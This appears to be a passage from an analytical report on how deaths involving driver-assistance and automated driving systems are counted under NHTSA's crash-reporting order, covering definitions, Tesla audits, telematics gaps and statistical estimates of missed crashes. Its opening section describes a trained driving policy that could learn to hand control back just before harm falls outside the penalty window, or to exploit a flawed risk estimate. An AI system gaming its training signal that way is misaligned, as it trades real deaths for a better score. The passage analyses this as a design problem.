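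| Every death, driver's attention known | 100 | 96 | 96 |
| Every death, simulated drivers too capable | 200 | 96 | 108 |

The last two policies have the same training score, so a developer can't tell from the score that one prevents four deaths and the other adds eight. To tell them apart, the developer has to keep the simulation running after the handover, with a simulated driver who is sometimes slow, confused or asleep, and check that driver's behavior against that of real drivers.

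Even then, some training settings indirectly reintroduce a time window. Training algorithms commonly discount later rewards, so a later penalty counts for less. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) uses a discount factor of 0.99 per step, with about ten steps per second. At that rate, a death 30 seconds away has about 5 percent of the weight of an immediate one (0.99 to the power of 300). This makes no difference if the crash would happen at the same moment with or without a handover. But if handing over avoids an immediate crash and leads to a worse one half a minute later, the policy will be penalized very little for the later crash. The simulated trips in that study also lasted only nine seconds, so anything later would not have counted at all.

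The alternative is to penalize the policy at the moment of handover for the expected harm, *h*, which a separate model estimates from the car's speed, the time left, the road and the driver's state. This penalty doesn't depend on a later crash, so the policy can't avoid it because the crash falls outside the counting window, and discounting doesn't shrink it. The penalty also varies less, which makes learning easier when deaths are rare. If each handover carries a risk of 0.14, the policy receives a penalty of 0.14 every time, instead of 0 in most cases and 1 in a few.

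The policy may learn to exploit errors in the risk estimate. If the model underestimates the risk on wet roads at night, the penalty for handing over there will be too small, and the policy will learn to do it more often. Developers could reduce this problem by basing the penalty on an estimate towards the high end of the plausible range, but that would also prevent some handovers that would have helped.

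The two repairs work best together because the estimate can guide training from moment to moment, and actual outcomes can show where the estimate is wrong. If the model predicts 28 deaths after 2,000 handovers and 45 people die, its estimate is probably too low, and the developer should correct it before training the next version. To make that comparison, the developer has to find out what happened to each car after the system switched off.

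## Which crashes count as involving the system

Whether a crash counts as involving the system depends on how the counting rule defines a system being on, a crash, and a car being involved in one. This is true even when the exact time the system switched off is known. A slightly narrower definition of any of these terms can remove a death from the count.

### "Engaged" and "crash" in NHTSA's order

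NHTSA's definition of "engaged" covers both a system in control of the car and an attempt to switch one on in the 30 seconds before the crash or during it, "even if the attempt is rejected, aborted, or underway."

A driver might press the button where the lane markings are too faint for the system to work, mistake the refusal chime for a confirmation, and let go of the wheel. If the car then drifts into oncoming traffic, a definition based on control would leave the crash out because the system never steered, although the crash probably wouldn't have happened in a car without the system. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice answering public comments on the order, gives mode confusion (a driver's mistake about what the car is doing) as one reason for keeping the 30-second window.

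*NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) lists a revised definition of "engaged" among the main changes that took effect in May 2023. A change in the count after that date may therefore be partly due to the new definition.

The order defines a crash as any physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A car with the driving system is involved if its steering, braking or acceleration contributed to another vehicle's impact, or if somebody alleges that it did, even if the car itself touched nothing. If the car swerves out of its lane and a motorcyclist dies hitting the guardrail while avoiding it, the crash counts, whereas a rule that required contact would leave that death out.

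Whether a death counts also does not depend on which vehicle, if any, the victim was in. A company that counted only deaths inside its own cars would leave out every pedestrian and cyclist those cars killed.

NHTSA says it made the definition broad and objective to leave companies fewer subjective decisions about which crashes qualify. When there is no contact, someone must still judge whether the car contributed. The definition helps by including allegations, so a company must report a crash once it learns that a witness blames the car, even if the company disagrees. But if a car swerves and causes a motorcyclist to crash, and nobody notices the swerve, the motorcyclist will probably appear to have crashed alone.

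### When only the cruise control is on

In its 2024 closing analysis, NHTSA used the name "Autopilot" only for cruise control and Autosteer running together. By that definition, Autopilot ends when a driver overrides Autosteer, even if cruise control is still maintaining the car's speed.

NHTSA nevertheless kept in its analysis the crashes that followed accidental overrides. It found 111 of them, none fatal, so a rule requiring both features to be on at impact would have excluded all the crashes in this group without lowering the death count.

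Another group of crashes may affect the death count more. NHTSA set aside 81 crashes, seven of them fatal, as unrelated to Autopilot or without full Autopilot engagement. Some of these drivers may have been using cruise control alone, and others may have been driving entirely by hand. NHTSA did not separate the two, so we can't tell how many of the seven fatal crashes happened with cruise control on.

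The SGO doesn't cover cruise control on its own, so the override crashes qualify only because Autosteer had been on within the previous 30 seconds. If a driver uses only cruise control for a whole trip and dies in a crash, the company doesn't have to report it. There is a reasonable case for excluding such crashes, since steering keeps a driver occupied, but it is weaker when the driver wrongly believes that the car is steering too.

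### Cars stopped in a live lane

A 2020 Tesla Model 3 was standing still in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Seminole County, Florida, at about 9:25 p.m. on October 6, 2025. A truck driver tried to avoid it but clipped its rear, and the Tesla ended up against the side of a second truck. The Tesla's driver, a 43-year-old man, died at the scene. The Florida Highway Patrol did not know why his car had stopped.

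Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* matches the crash to one of Tesla's reports to NHTSA by place, month, time, model and fatal outcome. Tesla had listed its driver assistance as "Verified Engaged", the car as "Stopped" and its speed as zero. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes a similar case in Mesa, Arizona. Another 2020 Model 3 had stopped on a freeway just after 3 a.m. on October 31, 2025, when a Ford pick-up hit it from behind and its driver died. Tesla's report again listed the system as verified engaged and the car as stationary.

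Neither report establishes that the system stopped the car. Electrek suggests phantom braking, in which a car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, but acknowledges that the Florida driver may have had a medical emergency while the system held the car. "Verified Engaged" may not mean that the system was on at impact, because if Tesla was using the order's definition, the system could have switched off up to 30 seconds earlier. Tesla redacted its account of both crashes, so the public can't check.

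The SGO covers both deaths because it applies regardless of who hit whom or why the car had stopped. A rule that counted only moving cars would drop both, and so would a rule that counted only cars that hit something. Both deaths would also go uncounted under the driving benchmark rule that clears a tested car of fault if it is stationary when another vehicle hits it.

Some in the industry want a narrower federal rule. William Kenton Marsh, who runs Robo Shepherd, asked NHTSA to replace "crash" with a category limited to events that the system contributed to, failed to prevent or could have made less severe. Marsh's *Proposal to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2026) would exclude crashes in which another party struck a car that was "stationary or passive (no ADS/ADAS contribution)". He argues that a manufacturer can't influence such crashes, and that counting them obscures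 the failures it can fix.

That argument is persuasive for a taxi waiting at a red light, but for the Florida crash the answer depends on the words in brackets. If the system braked for a shadow, it contributed to the death, and the crash would still count. If the driver fainted and the system stopped the car in its lane, people could reasonably disagree about whether it should have pulled over. Under Marsh's rule, the company would have to settle that question about its own product before deciding whether to report the crash to NHTSA.

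Marsh proposes a separate measure, the number of miles per needless stop. But he describes lower values as better, which is backwards, because a car that stops needlessly every 1,000 miles is worse than one that does so every 10,000.

NHTSA kept its definition, noting that automation can contribute to a crash even when the car is stationary. The order exempts crashes in which another vehicle strikes an ADS vehicle and the only result is minor damage, so the exemption can't remove a death from the count.

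### Safety monitors and remote operators

NHTSA's order includes crashes of test cars with a safety operator on board, because their technology still counts as an automated driving system (ADS). It therefore covers a crash in which the operator grabbed the wheel just before the car hit a pedestrian. A company might want to count only crashes without human supervision, which would exclude this one.

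The order's definitions don't mention remote driving, so the usual test appears to apply. If a remote operator takes control of a stranded taxi and hits a cyclist ten seconds later, the crash counts because the ADS was engaged within the window. If the operator has been driving for a minute, the crash apparently doesn't count, even though nobody was in the driver's seat. If the operator only gives advice, the ADS stays engaged and the crash counts.

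### Level 2 or ADS

A company reporting a crash must also classify the system as Level 2 or ADS. The reporting duty for a death is the same either way, but it differs for less serious crashes. For example, if a car slides into a ditch and needs towing, but nobody goes to hospital and no airbag fires, the company must report the crash if an ADS was engaged but not if a Level 2 system was.

NHTSA justifies the wider reporting duty for ADS crashes on the grounds that an ADS has more control over the driving. Until 2025 companies also had to report Level 2 crashes that ended in a tow. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticises the agency for dropping that requirement.

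Classifying a crash differently therefore can't remove a death from the order's coverage, but it can move the death to a different total. On its data page, NHTSA publishes one file for ADS crashes, one for Level 2 crashes and one for crashes where the company did not report the type of system. NHTSA leaves the third group out of its charts, so anyone who looks only at the charts will miss any deaths in that group.

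NHTSA is also working with companies to correct earlier reports that confused Level 2 systems with ADS. Even a few such errors could substantially change the ADS death count if that count is small. If the true totals were 50 deaths for Level 2 and two for ADS, misfiling one Level 2 death under ADS would lower the Level 2 total by 2 percent and raise the ADS total by 50 percent.

The agency has also changed its charts to sort crashes by the type of system that was engaged, rather than by whether the vehicle was equipped with an ADS. If a car has both a Level 3 and a Level 2 mode, a crash in Level 2 mode could have appeared in the ADS chart before the change and would now appear in the Level 2 chart. Comparing the old charts with the new ones could therefore show a fall in ADS crashes that comes only from the change in sorting.

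### The "Level 2 loophole"

The Dawn Project (2026), a group that campaigns against Tesla's FSD, argues that Tesla markets FSD as self-driving but uses the Level 2 label to avoid most of the reporting and liability rules for autonomous vehicles.

Federal rules require Tesla to report a fatal FSD crash just as it would a fatal ADS crash. The Dawn Project cites NHTSA data linking Tesla's technology to 59 deaths and 3,069 crashes since 2021. The Dawn Project's founder, Dan O'Dowd, refers to the deaths that the software "causes", but the federal reporting order covers crashes that involved the system, whether or not it caused them, so the data can't establish that FSD caused all 59 deaths.

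The argument is stronger about who chooses the label. A manufacturer can design and sell a system on the condition that the driver supervises it, even if many drivers don't. In its 2022 upgrade notice, NHTSA attributed Autopilot's classification to the manufacturer, describing it as a system "characterized by Tesla" as Level 2.

FSD in customers' cars is a production system that requires supervision, which counts against treating it as a prototype ADS under the order, even though Tesla presents it as a step towards a car that drives itself. The Dawn Project reports that Tesla's robotaxis in Texas also run on FSD, some of them with safety monitors. Closely related software can therefore be an ADS in a taxi under development and Level 2 in a private car.

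The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the industry's main trade group, argues that companies should not have to report Level 2 crashes at all, because these systems require the driver to pay attention and stay in control. It points out that Level 2 steering assistance was available in about half of new vehicles by model year 2025. Companies have to check every crash they hear about, and the industry submitted an average of about 18,000 injury, death and property damage claims and notices a year to NHTSA between 2018 and 2022. The group says NHTSA could still rely on those reports, consumer complaints and its recall powers.

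A supervised system is a different product, which may justify different engineering standards and a different division of blame, but it is a poor reason not to record the deaths. The safety case for a Level 2 system depends on drivers catching its mistakes, and crash reports are one of the few ways to find out how often they don't. The Alliance would rely on the old early warning reports of claims, which don't identify cars with Level 2 systems. NHTSA rejected the proposal, saying that Level 2 reports had informed numerous investigations.

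### The fatal crashes NHTSA set aside

Investigators also decide which crashes to include in their findings. NHTSA sorted the 956 crashes in its 2024 closing analysis into eight groups and excluded three of the groups.

| Group | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla struck something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Loss of control on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| Accidental steering override | 111 | 0 |
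| FSD Beta, an early version of FSD | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Excluded: indeterminate | 131 | 4 |
| Excluded: another vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Excluded: unrelated, or Autopilot not fully engaged | 81 | 7 |
| **Total** | **956** | **29** |

The excluded groups contain 39 percent of all crashes but 52 percent of the fatal ones (15 of 29). With so few fatal crashes, that difference could easily be due to chance. But counting only the retained groups leaves 14 fatal crashes, fewer than half the number that NHTSA reviewed.

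The evidence behind the exclusions varied in strength. NHTSA assessed crashes up to August 2022 in depth, using video, event recorders and logs, and excluded six of 15 fatal crashes. For the following year, it relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts, with video and logs for only some of the crashes, and excluded nine of 14. All four fatal crashes it attributed to another vehicle were in this later group.

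NHTSA had removed a similar share in an earlier review. By the time it upgraded the investigation in 2022, it had closely examined 191 crashes and removed 85, or 45 percent, because of outside factors such as another vehicle's actions or because the information did not support a firm conclusion. It had chosen the 191 partly because they had enough data for a detailed evaluation, so the share might have been higher among crashes with less data. The two reviews cover crashes from the same years and probably overlap, so they aren't independent evidence of how often exclusions are necessary.

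These exclusions make sense in a defect investigation, which looks for a pattern that the design could explain. In about half of the 106 crashes that remained after exclusions in 2022, the main factor appeared to be the driver's inadequate response. In about a quarter, it appeared to be the use of Autopilot in places or conditions where the owner's manual warned of limitations. Including crashes that had no usable data or in which a drunk driver crossed the median would have made those patterns harder to see. NHTSA also didn't need a complete death toll to show that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive.

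Excluding the indeterminate crashes from an estimate of total risk means assuming that the system was involved in none of them. A company whose cars record less data may then have a lower count. A better estimate would be a range. If Autopilot or FSD was on in the four fatal crashes that NHTSA blamed on another vehicle, those four and the 14 it retained make 18. Adding the four indeterminate crashes could raise the total to 22, and the last group could raise it to 29, although at least some in the last group probably don't belong. Even 29 would leave out any fatal crash that NHTSA never learned of.

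Excluding crashes caused by others also distorts comparisons with human drivers, unless the human figures exclude them too. Suppose human drivers and a driving system each have 100 fatal crashes over the same distance, 40 of them caused by somebody else. Removing those 40 only from the system's total makes the system look 40 percent safer, although both have the same fatal crash rate.

### One rear-end crash, counted by fault and by involvement

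In a hypothetical crash, a car is travelling along a clear highway with its Level 2 system on. The software mistakes the shadow of a bridge for an obstacle and brakes hard. The driver of the van behind is following too closely to stop, hits the car and dies. The police, who know nothing about the software, blame the van driver.

| Counting rule | Death counted against the system? |
|---|---|
| Fault, as the police assigned it | No |
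| Contribution, judged from the police report | No |
| Contribution, judged from the car's logs | Yes |
| Involvement | Yes |

An involvement rule would count a death even if the automated car had been waiting at a red light and its logs showed no contribution to the crash. This is the usual complaint about counting by involvement, and it is fair if the count is meant to allocate blame.

A worse problem with counting by fault to measure safety is that a system that brakes unpredictably can cause more people to run into it without ever being at fault. Suppose human drivers on a certain type of road are involved in 20 fatal crashes per billion miles and are at fault in ten of them. A driving system on the same roads is involved in 22 per billion miles and is at fault in seven. The system is 30 percent safer than the human drivers when crashes are counted by fault, but 10 percent more dangerous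 when they are counted by involvement.

An involvement count can still mislead if the system and the human drivers use different roads, because the system may encounter more bad drivers. The comparison therefore needs human figures from similar roads, counted in the same way. Adding different companies' involvement totals together can also count the same death twice. If cars from two companies collide with both systems on and one person dies, the death belongs in both companies' counts, but a national total should include it only once.

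## What the manufacturer does not know it need not report

A crash can meet every definition in NHTSA's order and never appear in the federal data, because a company's duty to report begins only when it learns of the crash. When the car is a privately owned Level 2 vehicle, the company may not learn of the crash for months, or at all.

### What counts as notice

NHTSA's order defines notice broadly. Notice includes information a company has received "from any internal or external source and in any form", so it can come from the car's data, a news story, a customer complaint, a lawsuit or a remark to an employee. The company need not have verified the information or agree with it.

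The one exception is a crash that a company knows about only from another company's report under the order. The company doesn't have to report that crash unless it has something materially different to add. This prevents duplicate reports without losing any crashes.

The word "received" weakens the order, because a company does not have to look for crashes or fit its cars with a data link. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* cites two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, that the federal National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. Ford already had programs that collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed them to transmit crash data. It learned of the San Antonio crash from a social media post two weeks after it happened, and of the Philadelphia crash when NTSB investigators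 contacted the company a month after it happened.

Ford learned of both crashes, so they are evidence of delay rather than of deaths missing from the count. But it learned of the San Antonio crash only because somebody posted about it, and not every fatal crash on a rural road at night will be posted about.

Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to make any manufacturer that can receive data from its cars, or monitor how they perform, responsible for identifying and reporting crashes. In May 2026 NHTSA kept the existing definition, noting that it isn't limited to telematics. The definition still doesn't help when no information arrives from any source. NHTSA plans to make the order a permanent regulation, which may give critics another chance to argue for the change.

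### How a crash reaches the company's servers

A car with telematics can alert its maker to a crash only if something triggers the alert, usually a crash sensor, and the car has a mobile signal and an antenna that survived the impact. The company's server then has to store the message, and a database search has to find it. Finally, an analyst or a program has to recognise that the crash is reportable and that the system was on during the 30 seconds before it.

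Where this chain breaks affects the company's legal position as well as its count.

| What goes wrong | What the company has | Has its duty to report begun? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing triggers an alert | Nothing | No |
| The car has no signal, or the crash breaks its antenna | Nothing | No |
| The alert arrives, but the database search misses it | Data on its own server | Probably |
| An analyst sees the crash but not that the system was on | Data on its own server | Arguably |

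The last two answers rest on a plain reading of the definition, which covers internal sources and electronic information. A company could still argue that it hasn't received information no employee has seen. In the first two cases, the company has no duty to report until it hears of the crash some other way.

When NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation in April 2024, it described how Tesla learns of crashes. Tesla largely receives crash data only when a pyrotechnic device fires, meaning an air bag, a seat belt pre-tensioner (which pulls the belt tight) or the mechanism in the hood that softens the impact for a pedestrian. The car also needs a mobile connection and an undamaged antenna to send the data. NHTSA found crashes with Autopilot engaged that Tesla's telematics had not alerted the company to, and concluded that Tesla was unaware of some Autopilot crashes, including severe ones.

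The trigger excludes a large share of crashes. Using national data for 2021, NHTSA found that air bags deployed in only 18 percent of police-reported crashes, so a company that relied on air bags alone could miss most of them. The share of Autopilot crashes Tesla hears about may differ, because the NHTSA figure covers all makes and all types of driving, and crashes at highway speed are more likely to set off air bags. Pre-tensioners can also fire when air bags don't, and Tesla hears of some crashes from customers and lawyers.

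The trigger can also distort research based on the reports. In *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4*, Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman (2025) analysed more than 2,500 reports made under the order up to July 2024 to get a "nationally representative" picture of crashes involving automation. They found that air bags had deployed in most of the crashes, and that Tesla had reported more crashes than any other company. Their data came from the whole country, whereas most earlier studies used only California's, but NHTSA warns against assuming that the reports are statistically representative of all crashes. Air bag deployments are common in the data partly because a deployment makes a crash reportable, and partly because it alerts Tesla to the crash.

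### The same crashes, two different counts

Most of the other Level 2 manufacturers that NHTSA questioned learned of crashes mainly when customers filed claims, which the manufacturers then followed up. This can distort comparisons between companies. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 police-reported crashes with their systems on, and the two sets of crashes are identical. The first company learns of 180 through telematics triggered by air bags, while the second waits for customers to file claims and learns of 50.

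If every crash the two companies know about is reportable, the first reports 3.6 times as many as the second (180 ÷ 50). With equal mileage, the second company's system looks that much safer, although the two systems are equally dangerous.

The figure of 50 is invented. NHTSA said that telematics did not fully account for the difference in crash reports between Tesla and its competitors, so some of the difference may be real. The agency also examined the circumstances of the crashes rather than relying on a simple comparison of rates. That approach can reveal a defect without a complete count, but it can't measure how much more dangerous one system is than another.

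A crash rate can be wrong even when a company knows its own mileage. Tesla counts its cars' miles through the same data link that reports crashes. If a car's modem never works, both its miles and its crashes are missing, so the effect on the rate may be small. If the antenna works for three years and then breaks in a fatal crash, the company has all the earlier miles but not the crash, and the rate comes out too low.

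### Why deaths are harder to miss

The bias is probably much smaller for deaths. A fatal crash is more likely to set off an air bag. It also brings police, local reporters and often a lawyer, and the company may learn of the crash through any of them.

Suppose two companies each have 100 fatal crashes. At the first, 90 percent of the crashes trigger an alert, 95 percent of those cars have a signal, and the antenna survives in 90 percent of the remaining cases. The server and the analyst each correctly handle 98 percent of the cases that reach them. Together, these five steps let telematics identify about 74 of the 100 crashes, although no step fails more than one time in ten. If the company learns of 80 percent of the other 26 through news stories, claims and police inquiries, it knows of about 95 in total. The second company has no telematics and learns of 80 through those same sources.

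| | First company | Second company | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crashes known, out of 1,000 | 180 | 50 | 3.6 |
| Fatal crashes known, out of 100 | 95 | 80 | 1.2 |

A ratio of 1.2 is far better than 3.6, but it could still reverse a comparison between two systems whose real death rates differ by 10 percent. The example may also be too optimistic, because it assumes that the other sources work just as well when telematics fails. A crash on an empty road may have neither a mobile signal nor a witness.

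Some deaths are also easier for the manufacturer to miss than others. A car can kill a pedestrian without an impact hard enough to set off its air bags. When a driver dies alone, there may be nobody left who knows that the system was on. The manufacturer may read about the death in a newspaper and still have no reason to connect it with its software, particularly if the car doesn't record whether the system was on.

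### The incentive not to know

A company that improves its monitoring has more reporting to do and its record looks worse, while a competitor that learns of crashes only from customers can comply fully with the order and look safer. Consumer Reports complained in 2025 that the amended order did not meaningfully address underreporting.

The incentive exists whether or not any company has acted on it. Companies also have good reasons to want crash data, such as fixing their software and defending themselves in court, and Tesla has kept its telematics despite the effect on its count. Ford's arrangement could simply be the work of a team that wanted performance data and never thought about crash reports.

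Consumer Reports' proposed remedy would help with companies that already receive data but don't search it for crashes. It would do less about companies that receive no data, and it might encourage them to keep it that way, because the new duty would apply only to companies with the technical capability. Requiring every new Level 2 car to send a basic crash alert would avoid that problem, but it would add costs and wouldn't help with older cars.

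### The audit of Tesla's late reports

On August 19, 2025, NHTSA opened audit query AQ25002, using its standard process for checking whether a company has complied with the law. The opening notice, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025), concerns Tesla reports dated several months or more after the crashes they described. For most of these crashes, the order then in force required a report within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash. Tesla had submitted many of the reports in a single batch and others on a rolling basis.

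The notice lists 123 reports. By comparison, NHTSA gathered reports of 510 Tesla crashes through the order in roughly the year ending in August 2023. The agency did not say how many of the 123 involved a death.

Tesla attributed the timing of its reports to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. Whether Tesla broke the rules depends on what the problem was. If the data were already on its server, Tesla probably had notice and reported late. If the cars had never sent the data, Tesla may have reported each crash within days of learning about it, even though the crash had happened months earlier. The audit also covers whether any reports are still outstanding and whether the reports Tesla filed include all the required data.

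NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter dated September 25, tried to establish which of these had happened. It asked Tesla for:

- the date on which it first received notice of each crash
- a chronology of system outages since August 2021 that affected its database searches or the flow of telematics
- any communication modules in the cars that had not worked as designed, leaving out those damaged in the crash
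- every reportable crash since August 2021 that customers had told Tesla about and Tesla had not reported

NHTSA included the last request because it had received allegations that customers were reporting crashes with Autopilot or FSD on, and that Tesla might not be passing those reports to the agency. This may have been the most revealing question in the letter, because a crash that Tesla never reported would not have appeared in NHTSA's review of late reports. NHTSA learned of the 123 late reports because Tesla eventually filed them, and *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (NHTSA, 2025) lists no owner complaints behind the audit.

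But a version of NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) dated October 10 appears to replace the September letter and moves the deadline from November 6 to November 21. It no longer asks for the list of unreported customer claims, and instead asks how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits, especially when Tesla's own data don't corroborate them. It gives no reason for the change.

An unverified complaint counts as notice. A company that waited for telematics to confirm each complaint would overlook the crashes that telematics had missed, and those are the crashes for which it most needs complaints.

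NHTSA also asked Tesla why it had not reported a particular crash. The agency identified it by a headline in The Independent about Tesla blaming a drunk driver, rather than a self-driving failure, for a crash that killed four people. Even if Tesla was right about the driver, it might still have had to report the crash, because the order applies when the system was involved, regardless of fault. But the letter doesn't establish that the system was on, and Tesla may have had a valid reason for not reporting the crash.

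The October letter also gives a little more detail about the cause of the delays. NHTSA understood that some data sources meant to identify reportable crashes had not worked as intended, and that Tesla had gone back through the "older data" to find what it had missed. The agency asked whether that work was complete and whether other sources might still have gaps. It also asked Tesla to explain some of the sources through which it had evidently learned of crashes it reported late, including a data privacy request, an employee's verbal notification and the NTSB.

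Tesla could face fines if it had notice and failed to report on time. The daily penalty is $27,874, and Claims Journal gives the maximum as just over $139 million. If NHTSA treated the 123 reports as separate violations in one related series, the fines would reach the maximum once the reports were an average of 41 days late, and further delay would not increase them.

NHTSA does not appear to have published Tesla's answers or closed the audit, so the public doesn't know when Tesla received notice of the 123 crashes or whether it has since found others.

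### Crashes without the right label

A manufacturer may have crash data but be unable to reliably pick out the relevant crashes. NHTSA reported this problem in its March 2026 document closing an investigation of FSD in poor visibility. Tesla had told the agency that limitations in its internal data and labelling prevented it from consistently identifying and analysing crashes in which FSD was engaged. NHTSA believed this could have led to under-reporting of the crashes it was investigating during parts of the period.

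Tesla admitted this, according to NHTSA, so it is better evidence than an outside critic's suspicion. But NHTSA did not estimate how many crashes were missing, and it was referring to the type of crash under investigation, not to every crash reportable under the order.

One of the nine crashes in that investigation, on November 28, 2023, was fatal. Tesla reported it 212 days later, on June 27, 2024, and the next day began developing an update to the software that detects when the cameras can't see properly. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. NHTSA did not say when Tesla first learned of the fatal crash. If Tesla learned of it shortly before reporting it, earlier notice might have led the company to start on the update months sooner. In that case, delays in crash data reaching the manufacturer can affect the number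 of real deaths as well as the number counted.

One of the seven report numbers listed for the investigation is also among the 123 late reports. The two lists alone don't show whether that report is about the fatal crash.

### Estimating the crashes that are missing

Researchers can sometimes use two incomplete lists of the same set of crashes to estimate how many are missing from both. The method is called capture-recapture because biologists use it to estimate animal populations by catching some fish, marking and releasing them, and later catching more. If a tenth of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish in the lake.

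For crashes, let *n*₁ and *n*₂ be the numbers on the two lists, *m* the number on both and *N* the unknown total. If the lists are independent, the share of the second list that also appears on the first (*m* ÷ *n*₂) should be about the same as the share of all crashes that appears on the first (*n*₁ ÷ *N*). Rearranging gives

*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*

Suppose a company has reported 40 fatal crashes under the order. A researcher working from news stories finds 30 fatal crashes with the same system on, and 24 of them are among the 40. The estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 24, or 50. The two lists together contain 46 different crashes, so about four are missing from both, and the company's reports cover about 80 percent of the total.

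These two lists are not really independent, though, because a news story counts as notice. A crash that makes the news is therefore more likely to end up in the company's reports, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The researcher can partly correct for this because the report form has a field for how the company first learned of the crash. If the company learned of four of the 24 shared crashes from the news, the researcher can remove those four from the company's list before comparing. The estimate is then 36 × 30 ÷ 20, or 54.

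Differences in severity cause a similar problem that is harder to remove. The company with 1,000 crashes and 180 telematics alerts might also receive 50 customer claims. Suppose the crashes divide like this:

| Crashes | True number | Telematics alerts | Customer claims | On both lists | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 200 | 160 | 40 | 32 | 200 |
| Minor | 800 | 20 | 10 | 0 | None possible |
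| All together | 1,000 | 180 | 50 | 32 | 281 |

Severe crashes are more likely to appear on both lists, so the overlap is large and the combined estimate is only 281, little more than a quarter of the true total. Estimating the severe crashes separately gives the right answer for them, but the minor crashes can't be estimated this way because they have no overlap and the formula would divide by zero. The method should work better for deaths, because fatal crashes are more alike in severity than crashes in general. They still differ in other ways, such as whether they happened in a city or on a remote road, and those differences can also make the estimate too low.

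The estimate can also be too high. A driver who knows that the car has already alerted the company may not file a claim, which reduces the overlap. The overlap also shrinks when researchers fail to recognise that two records describe the same crash. Outside researchers will miss some matches because NHTSA's public files give only the month and year of each crash and withhold the last six digits of the vehicle's identification number. If the researcher with the lists of 40 and 30 recognised only 18 of the 24 matches, the first estimate would rise from 50 to 67.

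Both lists also have to cover the same kind of event. In a letter to Tesla about whether FSD obeys traffic signals and lane markings, NHTSA mentioned 62 complaints, 14 reports under the order and four media reports. A driver can complain that the car ran a red light without hitting anything, whereas the order covers only crashes, so applying the formula to the 62 and the 14 would mean little even if the overlap were known. The letter's summary doesn't give the overlap, and the total would be 124 with an overlap of seven but 434 with an overlap of two.

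A better second list would come from records that the company neither supplies nor uses to find crashes, such as police reports linked to data from the cars' recorders.

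## Which crashes must be reported, and how the thresholds changed

Once a company knows that its system was on during a crash or just before it, the outcome of the crash determines whether the company must report it. Every version of NHTSA's order has listed death as a reportable outcome, for both Level 2 systems and ADS. The thresholds therefore don't exclude any crash that the company knows was fatal and that the order otherwise covers.

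Changes to the reporting thresholds can mislead people about deaths. Fatal crashes are rare, so analysts often use less serious crashes to estimate the risk of death, and in 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring reports of some of those crashes.

### Four versions of the list

NHTSA's original order of June 2021 required companies to report a crash at either level within one day of learning about it if it led to a death, a trip to hospital, a tow-away or an air bag deployment, or if it involved a vulnerable road user. A vulnerable road user is anyone who isn't inside a motor vehicle with more than three wheels, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. Companies also had to report every other ADS crash, however slight the damage, by the middle of the following month.

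In August, NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) changed only the online system for filing reports. That December, after public comments, NHTSA (2021) decided to allow five days to report crashes that qualified only because a vehicle was towed or an air bag deployed. The change took effect in May 2023 with NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023). According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023), the second amendment included changes that the industry had originally sought and NHTSA had informally agreed to.

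| Version | Level 2 crashes to report | ADS crashes to report | First report due after notice | Scheduled second report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | Death, hospital, tow-away, air bag, vulnerable road user involved | The same, plus all other crashes | 1 day; other ADS crashes monthly | Day 10, for one-day crashes |
| August 2021 (in force August 12) | No change | No change | No change | No change |
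| April 2023 (in force May 15) | No change | No change | 1 day for death, hospital or vulnerable road user; 5 days for tow-away or air bag alone; other ADS crashes monthly | Day 10, for one-day crashes |
| April 2025 (in force June 16) | Death, hospital, air bag, vulnerable road user struck | The same, plus tow-aways and most lesser crashes with property damage | 5 days; lesser ADS crashes monthly | None |

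Only the 2025 amendment shortened the list of outcomes. According to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, an update from another law firm, NHTSA significantly eased some of the duties but kept the order's basic structure, despite speculation that the new administration would repeal it.

### The rules since June 2025

Under the version now in force, NHTSA gives a company five calendar days, weekends and holidays included, to report a crash at either level if:

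- someone dies
- someone goes to hospital for medical treatment
- any vehicle in the crash strikes a vulnerable road user
- an air bag deploys in any vehicle in the crash

Harm outside the automated car can also make a crash reportable. If a Level 2 car clips a van and only the van's air bags fire, the car's maker still has to report the crash.

These criteria measure severity only roughly. A crash is reportable if a passenger goes to hospital for treatment of a sore neck, but a Level 2 crash may not be reportable if a passenger has a broken wrist set at a walk-in clinic.

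The third criterion was wider before June 2025. Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb, a Level 2 car brakes, and the car behind runs into it and dents both bumpers. Under the old rule, the maker had to report the crash if anyone alleged that the pedestrian had contributed to it, even though nothing touched her. The maker now has to report such a crash only if a vehicle hits the pedestrian or the crash meets one of the other criteria.

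A tow-away crash must be reported within five days only if it involved a vehicle equipped with an ADS. Because the wording refers to equipment, it appears to cover a car that has both a Level 3 and a Level 2 mode, even if only the Level 2 mode was on.

For less serious ADS crashes, the report is due by the fifteenth of the month after notice, which can be 15 to 45 days later. The company must report the crash if it reasonably expects more than $1,000 of property damage. It must also report a crash with less expected damage if the ADS vehicle was the only one involved, or if the ADS vehicle struck another vehicle or an object.

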